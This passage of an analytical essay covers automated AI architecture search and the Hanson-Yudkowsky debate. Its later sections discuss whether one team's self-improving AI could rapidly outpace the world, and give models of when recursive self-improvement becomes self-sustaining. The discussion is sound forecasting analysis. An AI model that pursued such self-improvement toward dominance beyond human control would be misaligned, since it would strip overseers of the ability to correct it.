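That figure overstates the search's contribution, because people had improved the transformer too. In a test at 537 million weights, the original design took 15,700 chip-hours to reach a target, a version with RMSNorm and SwiGLU took 4,600, and Primer took 3,800. On a harder target, Primer was twice as efficient as the improved version. But So and colleagues warn that training models of a fixed size for longer inflates Primer's advantage, because the weaker design has almost stopped improving. When they chose the best model size for each amount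 of compute, the scaling curves were roughly parallel, so Primer's gain stayed about constant. The squared function later became part of the NanoGPT speedrun recipe.

### Language models as designers

A language model that has read the research literature can propose changes that random mutation would almost never produce. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built from several language models. One proposes a design and writes the code, another runs the training and repairs errors, and a third analyses the results. The system started from DeltaNet, the linear-attention design that uses the delta rule, and could consult about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers.

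| Model size | Training tokens | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks |
| 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 classed as state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | All beat DeltaNet's average score, by 0.07 to 0.97 points |

The first version of the paper claimed 106 designs and compared them to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Some readers suspected that the winning scores were mostly luck. That is reasonable, because the best of 1,773 equally good designs would score about 3.4 standard deviations above their average by chance. Luck can't easily explain why three quarters of the designs passed the first stage, unless DeltaNet's score was unusually low. But the gains at the largest size look unreliable. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the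 tests that guided the search and by only 0.29 on new ones. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison, so differences of this size may mean little.

The comparison also gave each design the same number of training tokens rather than the same computing time. The five finalists processed 18 to 32 per cent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training and needed at least 40 per cent more memory. With equal time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, which might have eliminated some of the finalists' gains.

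Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from:

| Source of the ideas | All 1,773 designs | The 105 best |
|---|---|---|
| Published human research | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Results of the system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| New ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The classification is rough, but the successful designs were less original than the others, as Hanson's veterans would expect. The successful ones mostly used gates and convolutions to combine several paths through a layer, and seldom used exotic mechanisms, such as those borrowed from physics.

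The paper also reports that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the count would grow this way if every attempt had the same chance of beating a fixed baseline, even if the best design never improved. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs for architecture, so it isn't independent confirmation.

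AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, also combines a language model with evolution, but it can rewrite any program that a computer can score. *ArchAgent* (2026) used it on processor architecture rather than AI architecture. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for what a chip should discard from its fast memory, and a simulator measured how many instructions the chip would complete per cycle with those rules. The simulator gives a score without anyone having to build the chip, but designers of language models have no equivalent and must train a real model to test a design.

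Coding agents can also improve a training program directly. In 2025 *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents given the code for one record in the NanoGPT speedrun could reproduce the next, across 19 tasks. The best agents of the time struggled even when given detailed descriptions of the improvement. By June 2026, an AI research system held the speedrun record.

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training program, trains a small model for about five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and kept about 20 changes. On a larger but still fairly small model, these changes together cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to VentureBeat. Training was therefore about 12 per cent faster, an average of 0.6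 per cent per change. Typical edits alter the learning rate or the number of layers, so the agent is mostly tuning existing architectures rather than inventing new ones.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents can do more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments in 27 days to find a system that predicts collisions from dashboard cameras. The best result joined V-JEPA 2, Meta's video encoder, to Zipformer, a network designed for speech recognition. No person had proposed this pairing, so it was a real recombination. But the agents chose both parts from a preset list with 108,000 possible combinations, of which they tried at most a tenth. In a comparison limited to 50 experiments, their search scored only 0.02 higher than random search on a scale from 0 to 1.

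Language models may also run out of useful proposals. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), their designs improved quickly and then levelled off, and a conventional search starting from those designs improved them further. One reason is that each proposal is close to an independent guess rather than part of a systematic test of how several choices interact.

### A team of sixteen agents

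Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tried to prevent such a plateau. They ran sixteen agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave each one background notes from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents shared their results but also kept private notes. They had only 80 turns between them, so the program gave the next turn to the agent with the highest value of

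A = r + c √(ln N / n)

where r is the agent's average past reward, n is its number of turns, N is the total for all agents and c is a constant. In practice recent turns counted for more. After 64 turns, an agent with 16 of them would get a bonus of 0.51c and an agent with two would get 1.44c, so the program still returned to agents it had rarely tried.

The best of the 63 designs tested adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design based on the delta rule. The usual memory, a matrix W, predicts the value for a key k as Wk. The new design predicts c + Wk, where c is a list of numbers shared by all keys. When the prediction is wrong, c changes first, and W then corrects the remaining error. Suppose the right value is 10 and the prediction is 4. If the change to c removes half the error, the prediction rises to 7, and W has to correct only the remaining 3.

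The constant c works like the intercept in an ordinary regression, and another 2026 paper had already added an intercept to attention. The new element is the order of the updates, so by the stricter test of ancestry this is a recombination with one small invention. An agent first proposed updating W before c, which improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and recall. Another agent then reversed the order, updating c before W.

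| Test | Baseline, 150 million weights | New design | Baseline, 1.3 billion weights | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Recall of facts hidden in a text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

This comparison is fairer than the one for ASI-Arch, because Liu and colleagues gave all designs equal compute. The advantage remained at the larger size, but the gain in recall fell from 4.0 points to 0.4, and the reduction in perplexity fell from about 3 per cent to 2. The gain on common-sense questions partly reflects a weak baseline, since the older Gated DeltaNet scored 53.73 per cent at the larger size.

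The quick test used during the search was also misleading. On that version of the recall test, the new design scored 50 per cent and the baseline 29. In the full test of the same small models, the new design's lead fell from 21 points to 4.

### Why testing is the expensive part

Searches that used cheaper tests could try far more designs:

| Search | Designs tried | Test for each design | Largest model in later tests |
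|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | Thousands per second on each processor core | Tiny classification tasks | Two-class image tests |
| Primer, 2021 | About 25,000 | 1.1 chip-hours on average, 35 million weights | 1.9 billion weights |
| ASI-Arch, 2025 | 1,773 | About 5.6 chip-hours, 20 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
| Team of sixteen agents, 2026 | 63 | 150 million weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.3 billion weights |

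The rough formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 1.35 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for each small test by the sixteen agents and 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for each test at 1.3 billion weights. One larger test used as much compute as 58 small ones, nearly as much as the whole search. A test at the scale of GPT-3 would use as much as 400 of the larger tests.

Small improvements are also expensive to detect. Suppose that a model's score varies with a standard deviation of σ when only the random seed changes, and that researchers train each of two designs n times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a real gain g to be at least twice that error, they need

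n ≥ 8σ²/g²

Confirming a gain as large as σ takes 8 runs of each design, and confirming one half as large takes 32. As the easy improvements run out, each further one takes more runs to confirm, even if proposing it takes no compute.

ASI-Arch generated more candidates than it could test properly. Of the 1,350 designs that passed the first stage, about 1,200 were never tested at 340 million weights, and 100 of the 105 survivors were never tested at 1.3 billion. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) asserts that available compute, rather than the number of human researchers, now limits the rate of discovery, but its evidence comes from a benchmark that runs on one graphics chip.

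An automated search can produce many proposals but few good ideas. When Liu and colleagues removed the agents' different backgrounds, the search found its best design on turn 22 of 80 and never improved on it, although it tested slightly more designs than the full team. That design scored 0.54 on their combined measure of improvement, compared with 1.04 for the full team's best. These are probably single runs, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the extra tests clearly didn't help that search.

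Researchers can reduce the compute a search needs by stopping weak candidates early. Early stopping let So and colleagues cut the compute for their search by a factor of 21, from about 600,000 chip-hours to 28,000, and *AutoResearch-RL* reports a saving of up to 2.4 times. But this works only if early results predict later ones. Similarly, testing candidates on small models works only if the results predict how they will do in large models. For example, a search that tested only the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' two models would have rated sparse attention far lower than one that tested the larger.

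## What the claim implies for the pace of progress

The resources needed for testing limit how quickly people or programs can turn old parts into better designs. Hanson's conclusion from the lore was narrower and concerned whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson describes the scenario he doubted. A team discovers a powerful insight into thinking in general and builds an AI around it. The AI then finds further insights faster than all other research teams combined, and rebuilds itself to use them. It starts out knowing almost nothing, but after a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together. He left out the advantages any computer has over a brain, such as editable code, because every competing team would have those too.

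His case against the scenario can be set out in six steps:

1. New architectural concepts in AI are almost always rearrangements of older ones.
2. Powerful new insights into architecture are therefore rare.
3. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and a large one usually needs many small ones to support it.
4. Innovations come from a wide range of users and builders, so a single team will make only a few of them.
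5. The abilities of future AIs will come mainly from knowledge and computing power, and architecture will add little.
6. It is therefore quite unlikely that one team will find an architecture that takes it from tiny to dominant within weeks.

Hanson offered most of these as separate reasons, so the conclusion could survive if one of them failed.

The claim that new architectures are mostly rearrangements of old ideas holds up well for the transformer and most of what followed it. It doesn't follow that powerful insights are rare, because a rearrangement can be powerful, as the transformer was. They may still be rare, though. Of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested at several scales, only the move from the LSTM to the transformer clearly altered how fast models improve with compute. But one such change would be enough for the scenario if a single team could keep it to itself.

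Hanson went further in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a paragraph of fifteen arguments that Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Two of the arguments are that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that new architecture proposals were "increasingly rare". The second has held up poorly, since the transformer appeared the following year and Hanson's later post on Overcoming Bias describes AI developers as repeatedly starting over with new architectures. One reader of the passage complained that the works Hanson cited gave much weaker support than his assertions implied, and Muehlhauser agreed.

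The fourth step has better support. Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention within months, and most open-weight models share the same few parts. Google invented the transformer, the largest architectural advance of the period, but did not keep its lead. According to Transformer, OpenAI worked out how to scale up the architecture and sell it.

This depended on Google publishing the design. In one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when a design is "lumpy", meaning that its quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, so they disagreed mostly about how large these effects are. The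 leading American companies now disclose little about their architectures, which weakens the fourth step no matter how old the parts are.

### What human brains suggest

Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. *Debating Yudkowsky* lists them with Hanson's replies.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry, the choice of similar partners or abilities that help each other could explain this |
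| Human reasoning has many specific failings | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the failings may do little harm in real choices |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulated culture, which brings large benefits only past a threshold |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Some humans can't either, and nobody thinks they lack a special architecture |
| The invention of science allowed progress in many fields | Science needed enough people and communication, and brains did not change |
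| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture | They are a small community, and most AI researchers work on small insights |

A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but most of its architecture seems to be the same. Yudkowsky inferred that a fairly small change in design can have an enormous effect. He also saw no sign that evolution had needed anything like a thousand times as much selection to make that change. If he is right, the human brain is an example of a powerful rearrangement of old parts.

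Hanson explains the same facts through culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for it. He adds that whatever appeared first in humans didn't immediately increase the population they could support, but only made that capacity grow faster. This account is plausible, but the difficulty for his argument remains, because if a modest change took humans past a threshold, one might do the same for an AI.

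His point about copying seems stronger. Chimpanzees could not copy human culture, so they gained nothing from living alongside it. Societies that adopted farming or industry late still gained a great deal. AI companies hire from each other, read the same papers and buy the same chips, so they are much more like the late adopters than the chimpanzees.

### How uneven progress has been

Lumpiness affects when human-level AI might arrive as well as who builds it. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that if human-level AI were on average two centuries away and would come in one jump, the chance of it arriving would be 1 in 200 each year, or about 2.5 per cent over five years. If it instead took 200 independent steps, each with an average wait of a year, the average total would still be 200 years, but the standard deviation would be only √200, or about 14 years. Arrival within five years would then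 be practically impossible. Smooth progress therefore makes early arrival less likely, even if the average speed is the same.

Hanson gave three kinds of evidence that progress is fairly smooth. First, he said that in every academic field, the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. Second, he pointed to the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Third, he accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a big jump in AI, but he thought it was no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

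Citations are weak evidence because they measure researchers' attention, and a paper can be widely cited without making any system much better. The locomotives are a closer comparison. Hanson also said he could change his mind if shown examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He would have been especially interested in evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

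The transformer is the obvious candidate for such an innovation. Estimates of its share of algorithmic progress run from about 20 to 72 per cent on a logarithmic scale. If the share is 20 per cent, the transformer looks like one of the occasional bigger innovations Hanson describes. If it is 72 per cent, the transformer outweighs all other algorithmic advances combined, and progress looks much lumpier in AI than in locomotives. But by the higher estimate, part of its gain arrived gradually as training runs grew, which gave rivals years to adopt the design.

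In his 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that large language models were about as impressive as the best new systems of earlier decades had seemed. He judged the frequency and size of recent architectural innovations to be "within the usual long-term range of variation," but gave no measurements. He also reasoned that gains from architecture are probably smaller than gains from hardware, because algorithms as a whole have contributed about as much as hardware and architecture is only one part of algorithms.

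Hanson prefers to measure progress by the fraction of world income spent on AI systems, which he thought was still far from dominant. A reader pointed out that this measure could mislead if AI becomes cheap, because machines might do nearly all the farming, building and cleaning and still account for a small share of spending.

### A scorecard from 2023

In 2023 a reviewer of the collected debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson scored the predictions that later events could test. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which he had dismissed. He had also expected AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains, while Hanson had thought emulations slightly more likely to come first.

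Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one. The reviewer also credited Hanson with predicting that AI designs would converge on a standard, so that an improvement to one system would help many others. Yudkowsky had expected designs to stay so different that an improvement would help only the team that made it. Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better.

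The comments on the review show how hard the scoring was. The reviewer had leaned towards Hanson on whether AI needs a few big insights or many small ones, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One commenter replied that the main difference was far more compute, and expected someone to match GPT-4 within a few years using a simple program and at most two new insights. Others thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing, because companies mostly discard their old networks and train new ones from scratch. Another argued that Hanson's theory, which emphasized engineering each skill separately, implied that a general-purpose network should not work at all.

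The most important result here is that designs have converged. This supports the fourth step of Hanson's argument, because a rival can copy an improvement much more easily if it already uses nearly the same architecture. The result on computing power supports the fifth step.

### Why old parts can mean fast progress

Hanson thinks the economy could grow much faster even if AI advances in small steps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, and about a decade later may double every few months. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, and he expects the whole economy to speed up together, without one team taking over.

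Some economic theories even make recombination the source of growth. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared innovation to a research station that breeds better plants by crossing existing varieties. The number of possible pairs among n ideas is

n(n − 1) / 2

so 20 ideas give 190 pairs and 40 ideas give 780. Doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs.

Combining old ideas into new ones can produce a long period of slow growth and then an explosion. Suppose one untried pair in 100 yields a useful new idea. If there are already 50 ideas, each new one creates 50 untried pairs, which yield half an idea on average, so progress dies down. With 200 ideas, each new one leads to two more, and progress takes off. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* says that estimates of income per person over two thousand years have a similar shape. It also describes a 2019 working paper by Roger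 Koppl and colleagues, who got the same pattern from a random process in which any pair of components may produce a new one, and larger combinations may too, but less often.

But someone has to test the pairs, and *Recombinant Growth* mainly argues that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. If researchers can test only 100 pairs a year, and one in 100 works, they get one new idea a year whether they have 200 ideas to combine or 2,000. In AI, the capacity to test depends mostly on computing power and on the people or programs running the experiments. A field that only recombines old ideas could therefore progress as fast as this capacity grows.

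In a 2023 model, Charles Jones showed another way growth can stay steady. Researchers in the model draw ideas from a distribution where very good ones are extremely rare. For a simple distribution of this kind, the best of N draws is worth about ln N, so doubling the number of draws adds only 0.69. But if each draw is a combination of ingredients, of any size, then 20 ingredients allow about a million draws, and the best is worth about 13.9. Doubling the ingredients to 40 allows about a trillion draws and doubles the value of the best one, to about 27.7. This result assumes that researchers can find the best combination among a trillion, which again raises the problem of testing.

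Yudkowsky was unimpressed by such theories. In the 2008 debate he complained that the formula for recombinant growth fitted the data without being constrained by them, since many other formulas would fit equally well. He thought the mathematics mainly lent support to a good story. He did not object to modelling growth as such, and in 2013 he wrote a paper on the returns to improving intelligence. In *New report*, which announced that paper, he notes that several people had already proposed formulas for sharp speedups in economic or technological growth.

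More recent evidence addresses part of this complaint. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) divided patented anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. A drug counted as novel if it contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used, and as a recombination if it combined known groups for the first time. Novel drugs became rarer over time, and from 1990 to 2010 they made up 13 per cent of new drugs, while recombinations made up 79 per cent.

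In a model fitted to these data, removing recombination cut growth by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually to zero. These figures are model estimates, and allergy drugs may not behave like AI architectures. Although the field relies on recombination, drugs with new groups were worth more on average. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups raised the company's share price more and received more citations from later patents.

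Teng's data also support Hanson's point about sharing. More than half of the recombinations used at least one group that was new to the company and that another company had introduced. A company that relied only on its own discoveries would have missed most of the available improvements.

### If new architectures stopped coming

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms and data make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. Effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. Now suppose architecture supplies a certain share of the threefold gain, on a logarithmic scale, and architectures stop improving.

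| Architecture's share of the algorithmic gain | Yearly growth after it stops | Time to make five years of the old progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 3^0.8 ≈ 12.0 | 5.4 years |
| 80% | 5 × 3^0.2 ≈ 6.2 | 7.4 years |

The last column compares logarithms. For example, ln 15 / ln 6.2 is about 1.48, so five years of progress would take 7.4 years. Even if architecture supplied most of the algorithmic gain, losing it would slow this measure of progress by about a third. If compute stopped growing instead and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same five years of progress would take more than twelve.

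The sum is only an illustration, because it assumes that the ingredients contribute independently, which is false if the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A company that gave up on new architectures would also move its researchers to other problems, which might make up for some of the loss.

Some improvements will run out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient.

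Past shares of progress may be a poor guide to the future, mainly because extra compute might stop improving the current design. If that happened, a new architecture could suddenly contribute far more than its past share, because buying more chips would achieve little without one.

### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

Several prominent researchers expect the current approach to fall short. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying that scaling up language models alone won't lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped build the 2012 ImageNet winner, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". David Silver, who had led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, left and raised over $1 billion for a company whose systems are supposed to learn from experience without imitating people.

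Their best evidence is how much experience machines need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still sometimes makes strange mistakes. This is good evidence that brains learn more efficiently, but weaker evidence that AI needs the same efficiency to match human abilities, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes.

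Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, makes a claim about language models that resembles the one about architectures. He says they can recombine what they have stored but can't produce truly new ideas, because their architecture and weights are fixed after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning. It reported that its system suggested a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, produced a similar design when Transformer gave it the same problem. Scientists had also been publishing work on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part adds anything new.

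The blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AI needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in 2026, he denies that this puts human-level AI far in the future. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form the rule says that

chance of waiting more than t further years = a / (a + t)

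The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years. There is a 25 per cent chance of one within three years, since the chance of a longer wait is 9/12, or 75 per cent. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance within sixteen years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. He regards these waits as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers is growing so quickly.

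The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance as important as the transformer. It is also crude when applied to a field with few landmarks. Alexander's own list has none between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, yet a forecaster who applied the formula in 1970 would have expected the next one around 1973. So the argument shows that a new paradigm could come soon, but gives little reason to be confident that it will.

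Alexander's second argument depends less on dates. He thinks most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, a stage a new design could skip because the chips and data centres already exist. He also thinks past paradigms were useful mainly because they let scaling continue when more compute had stopped improving an older method. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress to resume from the same point at the same rate.

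A few months seems optimistic, since delta-rule layers took about five years to get from the first published version to K3. A design that doesn't suit graphics chips could take even longer. Alexander's argument works best for replacements that resemble the current design, such as hybrids with linear attention, which several companies have tested at large scale. It works less well for the systems LeCun and Silver have in mind, because these also need new kinds of data or experience.

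### Faster progress with the same architecture

Progress seems to have sped up recently without any publicly known replacement for the transformer. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The first reasoning models came out that same year, and their gains came largely from reinforcement learning.

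Closed models may have changed more than outsiders can tell, and the index depends on tests that companies may train for. But open-weight models from this period also improved a great deal while keeping the overall design introduced in 2017. This is fairly good evidence that progress can speed up while architectures change only in detail.

The speedup could also continue if AI systems help to improve their successors. A reader commenting on *Debating Yudkowsky* in 2011 argued that even if every insight is small, the first AI system to surpass the best human researcher might produce 10 or 100 times as many each week. Hanson's third step, that most innovations are small, doesn't establish how fast they come.

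Cunningham and colleagues worked out when such help would be enough to keep progress accelerating. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI improves faster and faster while the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. In their model this happens when

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another. The first measures how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The second measures how much research effort rises when AI improves by 1 per cent, and the third measures how much AI improves when its algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

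On a steady growth path, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort triples, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress differ widely, so estimates of the strength of feedback do too.

In a rough test, Cunningham and colleagues found that each additional point on Epoch's AI index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They used engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate the actual figure at around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but has been getting stronger.

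A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. The ratio of 9 to 15 is 0.6, so each gain in efficiency would lead to another 0.6 times as large. If extra staff and chips alone made algorithms 10 per cent more efficient, better AI would add about 6 per cent, that improvement would add another 3.6, and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. Progress would be two and a half times as fast as without the feedback, but it would still depend on a growing supply of people and chips.

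The result is also fragile. If the return to research were twice as high as the calculation assumes, the threshold would fall to about 7.5 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. That estimate relies on what engineers say about their own productivity.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. It finds that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without crossing it. The faster rise in Epoch's index is therefore not enough to show that AI is driving its own improvement. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later put the rise at about 14 points a year since September 2024, which looks more like a one-time speedup than continuing acceleration.

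New architectures could turn out to be the weak point in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architecture, which is expensive to check. They show how this could turn an acceleration into a temporary spurt. Suppose training needs two processes whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 2, then A is 1. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, A rises to 1.8. A can't exceed 2 unless the first process also improves, however efficient the second becomes. If AI can't speed up the development of better architectures, progress would stall in the same way. That would matter much less if other improvements could substitute for better architectures.

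A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become much better at optimising algorithms, where a program can score the result, while improving slowly at work whose quality is hard to measure. In that case AI research would accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

In 2008, Hanson made a related prediction using an imagined company, UberTool, whose tools help improve each other until it can take over most industries. In posts that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, he wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought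 useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart and the first humans differed in how strongly each gain led to the next. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but people still had to do all the research. Coding agents now do part of that research, so Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than it was in 2008.

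A tiny team would still struggle to use this feedback, because it would lack the chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Hanson's sixth step therefore looks sound for a small group with one clever design, but less so for a company that already has huge numbers of chips, keeps its methods secret and uses its best models for its own research before anyone else can use them.
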